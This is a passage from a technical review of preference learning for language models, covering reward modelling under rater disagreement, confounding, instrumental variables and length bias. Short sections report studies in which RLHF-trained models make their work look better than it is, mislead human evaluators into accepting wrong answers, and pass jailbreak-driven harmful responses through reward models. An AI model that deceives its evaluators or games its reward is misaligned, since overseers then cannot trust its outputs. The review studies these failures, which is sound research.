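which is b d log k more than a single round would give. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up, and they didn't test it. It also assumes that people can judge the new responses. If raters choose answers that merely look good, new comparisons will repeat the mistake. Nor do they necessarily help when the policy class is too weak, as Shi and colleagues' results for online DPO showed.

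Since people can label only some of the new pairs, Formenti and colleagues train two policies to find informative ones. The first writes a response, and the second writes an alternative, aiming to make several preference models disagree as much as possible about the pair. The first is trained to write responses for which such alternatives are hard to find. In small experiments with a synthetic judge, this produced more pairs on which the models' average prediction was wrong. The method assumes that disagreement indicates error, but models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

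Generating new responses without asking anyone to judge them avoids the cost of labelling. Song and colleagues' HyPO does this by keeping DPO's loss and adding a KL penalty measured on the policy's own responses. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise posts, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 44.4% and 69 for DPO. It still did worse than published PPO results. In a separate chat experiment, HyPO took 18 hours to train, compared with three for DPO.

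Pessimism lowers the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 2, give or take 0.2, and response B has 3, give or take 2. A pessimistic method compares the low ends, 1.8 and 1, and prefers A. The data then need to cover only the best policy, because uncertainty counts against any response they don't cover. Song and colleagues cite a proof of this by Wenhao Zhan and colleagues, but note that the algorithm requires too much computation for language models. Developers can approximate it by training several reward models and penalising disagreement, which again assumes that the models don't make the same errors.

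Song and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is too weak to enforce pessimism. The penalty averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a few enormous ratios add little to it. At a divergence of only 1, a policy can give a 10% probability to a response that has a probability of less than two in a million under the reference policy.

A stronger penalty would average the ratio itself. The chi-squared divergence does this:

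χ² = E_π[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − 1.

In the same example, the χ² divergence is about 5,700. Unlike KL, it also guarantees a limit on the reward error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean absolute reward error on the policy's responses is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. But the χ² penalty can't distinguish a rare response that the reward model overrates from a rare response that is excellent, so it works best if the reference policy already writes good responses fairly often.

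## What is estimated when raters disagree or judge badly?

RLHF and DPO learn one reward for each response, even though people may value the same response differently. Suppose raters compare two responses, A and B. A's reward is 0.4 higher than B's for 90% of raters, and B's is 5 higher than A's for the other 10%. Each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, using their own rewards.

The average reward across everyone is higher for B by 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.14. But people in the larger group choose A 60% of the time and those in the smaller group less than 1% of the time, so A wins 54% of the pooled choices. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices therefore gives A a reward 0.16 higher than B's.

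The strong preferences count for little because the probability of choosing B can't exceed 100%. Someone who prefers B by 5 already picks it 99% of the time, so preferring it by 50 would barely change the data. Training then magnifies the error. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, RLHF and DPO both produce a policy that writes A 83% of the time, whereas the best policy for the average reward would write B 80% of the time.

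### Pooled choices as votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which criteria they had in mind. They imagine a chatbot for students applying to college, most of whom come from well-off families. Most users prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. This benefits the majority slightly but does much greater harm to students who need the money.

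Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a response's average chance of beating the other responses in the data. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda's 18th-century voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate reward for every response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the result follows because the best-fitting rewards reproduce each response's average win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

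DPO's implicit rewards follow the same order, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. In one of their examples, three equally large groups have these rewards for summaries of different lengths:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
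| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward. But it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so if all three appear equally often in the data, RLHF and DPO rank it first.

The ranking also depends on which responses the developer sampled, as it did with Condorcet cycles. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, three responses have average rewards of 5, 4.5 and 4. DPO favours the best response by average when the worst makes up 2% of the responses in the data, but favours the second-best when the worst makes up 4%. To see how common this might be, the researchers estimated different political groups' rewards for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Sampling the options unevenly could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

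Pooling ranks responses by average reward if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each. Disagreement then acts like random noise. Even if most people prefer the response with the higher average in every pair, pooling can produce a different ranking, because Borda counts also depend on the size of each majority.

### Distributional reward models

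Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a distribution of rewards. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and estimates the chance that a rater picks A over B as

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices, as in ordinary reward modelling. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context affects how people judge a response.

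"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" tests the idea on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model doesn't see which criterion applied. In models trained on each half separately, the text explained 89% of the estimated variation in reward for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. In the model trained on the combined data, it explained only 53%, so the model had detected the hidden criterion.

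The clash between criteria may also explain some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts. Another distributional version, which spreads probability over a set of fixed reward levels, did so for 32% in its basic form. Scoring each response by the first percentile of its distribution reduced this to 13%, with 66% accuracy at judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the standard model. The researchers scored existing responses and did not train a policy.

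### What anonymous choices leave open

A uniform population in which everyone prefers A by 0.16 would choose A 54% of the time, just as the divided population from the start of this section does. But the average reward is higher for B in the divided population and for A in the uniform one, so no method that uses only the pooled choices can pick the response with the higher average reward in both.

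If developers don't know who made which choice, they can't learn how responses rank by average reward, so they can't learn which policy maximises it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this for people who always choose the response they value more. Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous choice model, including Bradley–Terry.

The variance of A's lead across people, which measures how much they disagree, is 2.6 in the divided population and zero in the uniform one. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can recover even this variance from anonymous choices. M-estimators are methods that minimise an average loss over the records, and they include reward-model fitting and DPO.

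Distributional reward models are M-estimators too. The spread they estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distributions and on the assumption that a rater's rewards for the two responses vary independently. A wide distribution is a good reason to look more closely at a response, but its width doesn't measure how much people disagree.

Shirali and colleagues argue that comparisons also can't support an alternative to the average, such as choosing the response whose lowest reward across groups is highest. Adding 10 to every reward in one group doesn't change that group's choices, but it can change which response has the highest minimum. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards ranks responses the same way whatever constant is added to each group's rewards. They take the plain average as the natural choice, since other weights would count some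 people more than others.

### Several judgments from one person

Asking each rater to choose twice would distinguish the two populations. If the two answers are independent given the person's rewards, 57% of people in the divided population choose the same response both times, compared with 50% in the uniform one.

Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to correct DPO. Let d be A's average lead in reward and V the variance of that lead across people. The overall chance of choosing A is then approximately

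σ(d) + ½ σ″(d) V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. DPO uses only the first term. To estimate V, let p be the overall chance of choosing A and J the chance that the same person chooses it twice. Then V is approximately (J − p²) / σ′(d)², where σ′ is the first derivative. Raters don't actually have to see the same pair twice. A separate model can learn to predict J from different comparisons, as long as the data show which ones came from the same person.

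The researchers call this a first-order correction. In the divided population it makes the answer slightly worse, raising A's estimated lead from 0.16 to 0.18 when B should lead by 0.14. Variance measures how much people disagree, but it doesn't capture the fact that all the strong preferences are for B. The correction worked better in a simulation with three equal groups who liked different responses. DPO favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

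A developer can recover the average reward exactly if they know the groups and ask one person from each about every pair. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that such a panel unanimously chooses A rather than B are e raised to the sum of its members' reward differences. A modified DPO that trains only on unanimous panels therefore learns the average reward. A representative panel from the divided population has nine people who prefer A by 0.4 and one who prefers B by 5. The odds are e^(9 × 0.4 − 5), or about 1 to 4, which favours B, as the average reward does. But only about one panel in 3,000 would be unanimous.

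Methods like DPO cannot avoid this waste. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss that recovers the best policy directly must ignore panels that disagree. They tested the version that uses only unanimous panels on HH-RLHF, with three simulated groups who cared only about length. It raised the policy's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, they resampled each panel's answers until all three agreed, so the test doesn't measure the effect of discarding data. Fitting a reward model for each group and averaging the scores would use all the data, but each group would have to supply enough to fit its own model.

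Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that rankings of three or more responses identify people's underlying preferences. Choices between two responses are not enough, even with unlimited raters, when each rater makes a limited number of choices.

This is compatible with Shirali and colleagues' result, because even an anonymous ranking links several judgments to one person. Suppose half of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Raters split evenly on every pair, just as they would if everyone ranked at random. But nobody in the split population puts B first, whereas a third of random rankings put B first.

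How much we can learn from knowing which choices came from the same person depends on our other assumptions. If each person chooses twice between the same two options, we can determine only the mean and variance of people's choice probabilities, which many different populations share. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can identify the whole mix of rater types if reward is a weighted sum of known features and some further conditions hold.

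Some developers already collect rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, but splitting each ranking into separate pairs discards the information about which pairs belong together. Chidambaram and colleagues instead sort raters into types and train a policy for each. They then combine the policies to minimise the largest shortfall for any type compared with its own best policy.

### Response times

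Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose recording how long each choice takes. Their method can recover the average preference from a single anonymous choice per person.

It relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology. A person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches either b, when they choose the first, or −b, when they choose the second. The total drifts at an average rate v, the difference between the two options' rewards for that person. If one ignores how long the person takes to choose, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, and the probability that they choose the first option is σ(2bv).

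Decision times add information because people with strong preferences decide faster. If b is 0.5 in the divided population, the people who strongly prefer B take, on average, about 40% as long to decide as those who mildly prefer A.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time, with the largest weights for very fast choices. They multiply the weight by 1 if the person chose the first option and by −1 if they chose the second. For a person with drift v, this product averages exactly v, so averaging it over everyone gives the population's average preference. They estimate b from the fastest choices.

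The main assumption is that everyone has the same b. If b varied, a cautious rater who takes longer over every decision would look like someone with weak preferences. The basic model also leaves out the time it takes to read the options, although the paper discusses an adjustment. When people compare two long chatbot responses, reading could take up most of the time, and reading time would vary with the length of the responses.

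In simulations, the error of a Bradley–Terry fit stopped falling as data accumulated, while the new method's error kept falling. The researchers also used real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They estimated each person's preferences separately and averaged them, then tried to recover this average from anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the new method's estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the average, where 1 means a perfect match in direction. Bradley–Terry reached about 0.994, so ignoring response times did little harm in this case. Nobody has shown how the method performs on comparisons of language model responses, because the standard datasets don't record response times.

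### Is pooling a bad way to vote?

Researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, judge voting rules by whether they satisfy certain axioms. One axiom, robustness to clones, requires that adding a near-copy of one response should barely change the rewards of the others. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled Bradley–Terry fitting violates this axiom. In the earlier example, where DPO's favourite changed as one response went from 2% to 4% of the data, adding a few paraphrases of that response, which language models produce easily, would have had the same effect. One remedy is to give less weight to responses that have many close neighbours, but the developer must then decide how to measure closeness.

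The winner of the vote can also have a much lower average reward than the best response. Halpern and colleagues report bounds from *Distortion of AI Alignment* for rewards between 0 and 1, where a person picks one response over another with probability σ(η × difference in reward). When η is large, the best response's average reward can be at least about η times that of the response with the highest Borda count. For Nash learning, the worst-case ratio is about η/2, and no method can guarantee a lower one from one comparison per person.

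Even so, averaging people's choices may be an acceptable rule, since it favours responses that most people find tolerable over those that divide them. Maximising average reward would give 90% of the divided population the response they like less, because the other 10% feel strongly. That seems right if the 10% are students who need a grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

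Averaging rewards across people also requires one person's unit of reward to equal another's. The Bradley–Terry model sets each person's unit by how consistently they choose, so a decisive person would count for more than someone who cares just as much but wavers. Shirali and colleagues favour the average but accept that the choice of rule is a social and policy question. The Borda count is harder to defend in practice than as a general way of weighing people's opinions, because in practice the candidates are whatever responses the developer sampled.

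### Answers without a settled preference

So far, this report has treated every choice as expressing a preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that an even split between two responses has several possible explanations. Every rater may be torn between the two, half may always choose A while the other half always choose B, or nobody may have a preference but the form makes them pick one. Anonymous two-way choices look the same in all three cases.

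If disagreement is lasting, raters who are asked the same question twice will disagree with each other more often than with their own earlier answers. Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference. A developer could then average out the noise, personalise the model where disagreement lasts, or ask a clearer question where people have no view. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators only on simulated data, and they assume that a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first.

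In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many recorded judgments don't reflect any preference. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people often gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

PRISM looked for people who had rated nearly identical material more than once. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the response and the model were exactly the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

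Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. They inferred this from the content and the scores, so other explanations are possible. For example, PRISM participants could rate up to four responses side by side, and the same greeting may deserve a lower score next to a better one.

The team also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. When one person rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

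Random answers would be a fairly mild problem. If 20% of raters answered at random, a true lead of 1 would be estimated as 0.78 and a lead of 5 as 2.1, but a two-way comparison would still favour the same response. The inconsistency in PluriHarms was not random in this way. The more consistent half of raters rated harm 13 points higher, on average, than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

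The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Anyone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent, so filtering may simply select strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They also accept that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier than judging harm in the abstract, and that many such choices probably reflect stable preferences.

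### When raters can't see what matters

Raters can agree with one another and give the same answer every time but still be wrong, so repeating questions doesn't detect this kind of error. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) studies raters who see only part of what a model did. In its example, a model runs commands to install software. Two attempts both produce an error, but one hides the error message, so the rater thinks it went better and prefers it.

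RLHF then trains the policy to maximise how good raters believe its work is. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting policy makes its results look better than they are, sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, or does both. If the developer knows what the raters saw and how they formed their beliefs, the raters' choices can sometimes still identify the true reward. In other cases, several different rewards fit the choices equally well, and collecting more choices of the same kind can't determine which is right.

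Wen and colleagues (2024) measured a similar effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered questions about a long passage or solved programming problems. RLHF made the model's answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

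## When does a learned reward reflect causes rather than correlations?

A reward model can learn the wrong thing from raters' choices even if every rater judges well. A feature of a response may predict what people choose because it often occurs with something they care about, or because the people who see it most often have unusual tastes. The reward model then predicts choices well on data like its training data, but may fail once training changes the policy's responses or different people start using it.

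Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat this as a causal inference problem. The prompt and the two responses are like the treatment in a medical trial, and the rater's choice is the outcome. Let L(x, y, y′) be 1 if a rater would choose y over y′ for prompt x, and 0 if they would choose y′. The data contain these potential choices only for the prompts and response pairs that raters saw.

### From recorded choices to rewards

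Three conditions connect the recorded choices to the potential ones:

- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the rater's potential choice for the prompt and pair they saw. This fails if the choice also depends on something the record omits, such as which response appeared first or what the rater had judged just before.
- **Unconfoundedness:** the prompt and pair a rater sees are independent of their potential choices.
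- **Positivity:** every prompt and pair has some chance of appearing in the data.

Write T for the prompt and pair that a rater saw, and L for the recorded choice. For any particular prompt and pair t = (x, y, y′), the share of people who would choose y is

P(L(t) = 1) = P(L(t) = 1 | T = t) = P(L = 1 | T = t).

The first step uses unconfoundedness, which means that people who saw t would choose as everyone else would if shown t. Positivity guarantees that some people saw t. The second step uses consistency. The final quantity involves only recorded data, so we could determine it with unlimited data.

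If the potential choices also follow the Bradley–Terry model, the same share equals σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where r is the potential reward. Inverting σ gives

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = log[P(L = 1 | T = t) / P(L = 0 | T = t)].

Differences in potential reward are therefore identifiable. When people have different rewards, the right-hand side still describes how a random member of the population would choose, but it may not equal the average difference in reward, as the previous section explained.

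### Covering features instead of texts

Positivity, like coverage, can't hold in any useful sense over all texts, because any real dataset leaves out almost all possible pairs.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar weaken the condition by assuming that the reward depends on the text only through a few latent features g(x, y), such as how truthful a response is and how closely it follows the instructions. Any two responses with the same features then have the same reward, so what we learn from comparing one pair applies to every other pair with the same features. The data therefore need to cover combinations of features rather than individual texts.

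With three yes-or-no features, there are eight kinds of response and 28 pairs of different kinds. With 20, there are about a million kinds and 550 billion pairs. The assumption therefore helps most when there are few features or their effects combine simply. If the effects just add up, as in the linear reward model described earlier, it is enough for the feature differences in the data to vary in every direction.

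The features are also unlabelled. A reward model must learn from the texts which features matter, and it can easily confuse two that usually occur together.

### When two qualities go together

Suppose half of all responses are truthful and half follow the instructions. If the two qualities are uncorrelated, in one random pair in eight the rater must choose between a truthful response that doesn't follow the instructions and an untruthful one that does. If their correlation is 0.9, this happens in only one pair in 800. Latent positivity still holds, but very few comparisons show which quality people care about more.

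Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of such a correlation using UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses for truthfulness and instruction-following, among other qualities. They raised the correlation between these two scores in the training data from 0 to 0.9, then tested the reward models on pairs where the scores were related differently. Accuracy on these pairs fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Since guessing would score 50%, the models lost almost half their advantage over chance. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

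This failure can occur without confounding. A large enough dataset should fix it if some pairs separate the two qualities, but deliberately finding or writing such pairs is more efficient. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions of this kind over collecting more observational data. The next section covers length and formatting, the best-known features that reward models score as if they were quality.

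Earlier robotics experiments showed that a reward model can be right about nearly every test comparison and still produce a useless policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, simulated three tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on someone's arm. For each task, they generated 52,326 comparisons from a known true reward rather than from raters, whose tastes might differ. They fitted a reward model to the comparisons, trained one policy on it and another on the true reward, and measured how often each policy succeeded.

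| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so the fault was in the reward and not in the reinforcement learning that optimised it.

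In the feeding robot's training data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so the signed distance from the mouth shrank along with the actual distance. The reward model relied on the signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The policy therefore learned to move the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. In the reaching task, faster movement was slightly correlated with success, so the robot folded its arm and spun.

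Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- **Irrelevant inputs:** removing features that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was itself one that mattered.
- **Noisy choices:** noise in the comparisons made the policies much worse, but test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.
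- **Missing inputs:** when the reward model couldn't observe the food on the spoon, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward.
- **Complicated causes:** more data, a larger reward model and noise-free choices all failed to fix the scratching task. Performance improved drastically once the researchers gave the reward model a ready-made feature indicating whether the robot had scratched.

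Penalising the policy for leaving the training data made performance even worse, because the policy exploited the penalty too. That penalty relied on a separately trained network, unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, which compares two known policies. The reward models were also tiny networks trained from scratch, whereas a language model already represents many useful features before it is trained on comparisons. The experiments therefore can't establish how often RLHF fails this way, but they show that accuracy on held-out comparisons, a common way to evaluate reward models, can't rule it out.

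### Doctors and patients

Confounding is harder to fix because it misleads even with unlimited data. Some numbers make Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's earlier example of medical experts clearer.

Suppose 20 doctors and 80 patients each ask a chatbot one medical question and choose between a technical answer and a plain one. Whatever the question, doctors choose the technical answer 90% of the time and patients 10% of the time. But 18 doctors and only eight patients ask about a specialist topic, such as how two drugs interact.

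Of the 26 people with specialist questions, about 17 (65%) choose the technical answer. Of the other 74 people, about nine (12%) do. A reward model fitted to these choices would assign technical answers a higher reward for specialist questions, by log(17/9) = 0.64. But if all 100 people saw the same question, 26 (17 + 9) would choose the technical answer, whatever the topic. The correct difference in potential reward is therefore log(26/74) = −1.05.

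Whether 0.64 is a mistake depends on who will use the model. If doctors continue to ask most of the specialist questions, 65% is an accurate prediction of what the people asking them will choose. Frauen and colleagues' setup suits this kind of prediction because it takes the prompt as context and only the pair of responses as the treatment. The estimate becomes a problem when the mix of people changes. If many more patients start asking about drug interactions, the reward model will favour technical answers that 90% of them would reject.

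Kobalczyk and van der Schaar contrast prompts that raters write themselves with prompts assigned at random. In the example, a developer could collect the 100 questions and give each one to a randomly chosen person to judge. Doctors would then judge about a fifth of both the specialist questions and the others, and the technical answer would win 26% of the time for both kinds of question. Unconfoundedness would hold because the developer assigned the questions at random, even if nobody knew who was a doctor.

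Randomising prompts does not fix other problems. The estimate still pools people who want different things, so a policy trained on it would give doctors plain answers that most of them don't want. It also describes only the people in the rater pool, who may not resemble the model's users. Some features of the responses still occur together. Randomising also makes raters judge answers to questions they might never ask, so a patient may prefer an explanation of drug interactions because it reads well, without being able to tell whether it is right.

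If the developer can't randomise but knows each person's profession, they can weight the two groups by their shares of the population, as in the restaurant example:

P(L(t) = 1) = Σ_c P(c) P(L = 1 | T = t, c),

where c is the profession. For the specialist questions, this gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, the right answer. It requires that profession is the only confounder and that some patients ask specialist questions.

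### When the objective matches the prompt

In their second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar test what happens as a confounder and the type of prompt increasingly coincide. They use HH-RLHF, where raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness, on ordinary requests, and the rest by harmlessness, on conversations meant to draw out harmful answers. The rater's objective is a confounder because it correlates with both the type of prompt and the choice.

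The researchers relabelled the data so that either objective could apply to either type of prompt, then varied how closely the two matched in training. They tested the reward models on mismatched prompts, such as an ordinary request judged by harmlessness. Besides a base model, they tried two designs that use a record of each rater's objective:

- **The multihead model** shares most of its layers between the objectives but has a separate output for each. It can learn from all the data what a response is like, and then score it differently for helpfulness and harmlessness.
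- **The adversarial model** adds a network that predicts the rater's objective from the shared layers' output. Training adjusts the shared layers to make this prediction fail, which should remove clues about the type of prompt and leave features that work for both.

These designs can make a reward model more robust by using scarce mismatched examples more efficiently, but they can't make up for having none in the training data. When the objective and the prompt type coincided completely, every model scored below 55% on mismatched prompts, little better than guessing. Such data violate positivity, as the doctors' and patients' data would if no patient asked a specialist question.

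The adversarial model also assumes that the type of prompt does not affect what counts as a good answer. If that is false, hiding the type from the reward model removes information it needs to score answers. For instance, a refusal is almost never a helpful reply to an ordinary request, but it may be the best reply to a dangerous one.

Both designs require knowing each rater's objective, which most datasets don't record. Anthropic's data record it only because the company collected the two halves separately. The distributional reward models in the previous section can reveal that some hidden criterion affected the ratings, but not which rater used which criterion. Developers who are still collecting data could fill this gap with little effort by asking raters what they were looking for, as long as the raters can say.

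### Instruments for confounders that nobody recorded

If the confounder is unrecorded and the developer can't assign prompts at random, an instrumental variable may help. An instrument is something that nudges which prompts or responses people see but has no other connection with their choices. For example, the chatbot's home page could suggest a specialist question to a random half of visitors. Suppose this raises the share who ask one from 26% to 46%. The effect of asking a specialist question on the chance of choosing a technical answer is then

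(change in the share choosing technical answers) / (change in the share asking specialist questions).

In the example, the suggestion doesn't change which answer doctors and patients choose, so 26% choose the technical answer with or without it. The estimated effect is 0 / 0.20 = 0, which is correct, and calculating it doesn't require knowing anyone's profession. Comparing people by the question they asked would have given an effect of 53 percentage points.

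A valid instrument must meet three conditions:

- **It changes what people see.** A suggestion that everyone ignores leaves a zero in the denominator, and one that few people follow gives a very noisy estimate.
- **It is independent of the hidden confounder.** Showing the suggestion at random ensures this. Showing it to people who have read medical pages before would not.
- **It affects choices only through what people see.** This would fail if the suggestion made visitors expect technical answers even to their own general questions.

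Randomisation can't guarantee the last condition, and the data usually can't confirm it. When the effect differs between people, the ratio describes only those who changed their question because of the suggestion. This holds only if the suggestion doesn't discourage anyone from asking a specialist question.

Versions of these conditions come from research on reinforcement learning with hidden confounders. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) studies sequential decisions, so it requires a new instrument at every step, with no direct effect on the current reward or on anything later. *Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs* (2022) adds a coverage condition for the instrument. Coverage would be a serious obstacle in reward modelling, because the home-page suggestion identifies only one effect, whereas a reward that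 depends on ten features needs instruments that move all ten in different combinations.

Proposals for language models have not yet overcome these difficulties. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests assigning response templates at random, so that the format of an answer varies independently of its content, and using the template as an instrument for the quality of the response. The paper doesn't test the idea. The estimate is Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D), where Z is the template, D the quality and Y the preference, which is a more general form of the ratio above. To be a valid instrument, the template must change the quality of the response and affect choices only through that quality. Raters often react to format directly, which would violate the second condition.

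Frauen and colleagues' review cites *Aligning as Debiasing* (2024), an instrumental-variable framework by Yu Xia and colleagues that deals with a different kind of confounding. Xia and colleagues argue that associations between phrases in the pre-training data and the prompts lead a model to write biased text, and use the reward model as an instrument to correct this. A reward model fitted to the doctors' and patients' choices would already contain the confounding in those choices, so it couldn't serve as an instrument for removing it.

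Developers also need instruments less than economists do, because they can often randomise the treatment itself. They decide which responses to generate and, with paid raters, who judges which prompt. Instruments are more useful for prompts that people write themselves.

### Working without an instrument

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis on learning from fixed datasets, reviews two other approaches. One uses proxies, recorded variables that carry information about the hidden confounder. For instance, the vocabulary in someone's earlier prompts might indicate whether they are a doctor. The other, pessimism, avoids actions whose value remains uncertain because of possible confounding. Neither approach has an established version for preference data.

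Sensitivity analysis instead measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses a standard version with one parameter, Λ. In the example, Λ limits how far any hidden trait can raise or lower a person's odds of asking a specialist question from the overall odds of 26 to 74.

If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding and the observed 65% is correct. If Λ is 2, a trait can at most double or halve the odds, and somewhere between 41% and 78% of all 100 people would choose the technical answer to a specialist question, so the data no longer show which answer most people prefer. The true figure of 26% is outside even this range, because being a doctor multiplies the odds by about 26. The method therefore depends on choosing a realistic Λ, which the paper calls an unresolved issue. One option is to assume that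 hidden traits affect the odds no more strongly than the recorded ones do, but that would be badly wrong here if profession were the trait nobody recorded.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, apply similar reasoning to models used on texts or people that differ from those in their training data. They count as omitted variables both facts outside the text, such as who labelled it, and information in the text that the model's internal representation has lost. When a model loses such information, even a complete record of every rater would not guarantee unconfoundedness.

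They prove that the resulting error in a model's estimated loss is at most

ρ C_Y C_D σ ν.

The data determine σ, which measures how badly the model's representation of the text predicts the loss, and ν, which grows as the training texts and the target texts overlap less. The other three quantities are assumptions about the omitted variables: how much they would improve the prediction of the loss (C_Y), how much they add to the difference between the two populations (C_D), and how closely those two contributions are related (ρ). A developer can then train the model to do well in the worst case these assumptions allow. With some labels from the target population, they can also calculate how strong the omitted variables would have to be to explain the model's performance there.

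## Can rewards be corrected for length, format and other irrelevant features?

Suppose every pair in a dataset contains a correct answer and an incorrect one. Raters always choose the correct answer, which is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. A reward model that scores answers only by word count will predict 80% of the choices. It will do just as well on held-out pairs from the same source, because the longer answer is usually the correct one there too. The problem appears only when a policy trained on that reward starts writing long answers whether or not they are correct.

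Length usually predicts people's choices less well than this, but reward models can still rely on it. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied WebGPT, a set of human judgments of answers to open-ended questions. People chose the longer answer only 56% of the time, yet the scores of a reward model trained on these judgments had a correlation of 0.72 with length among responses to the same prompt. On most training pairs, the model never became confident about which answer was better. When it did become confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, even if people had chosen the shorter one.

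PPO then increased the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27% for a set of synthetic dialogue preferences and 53% for technical questions from Stack Exchange.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. On WebGPT questions, the resulting policy beat the initial model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary PPO. The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but they weren't simply rewarding length, because the longest of eight answers from the initial model won only 48% of the time.

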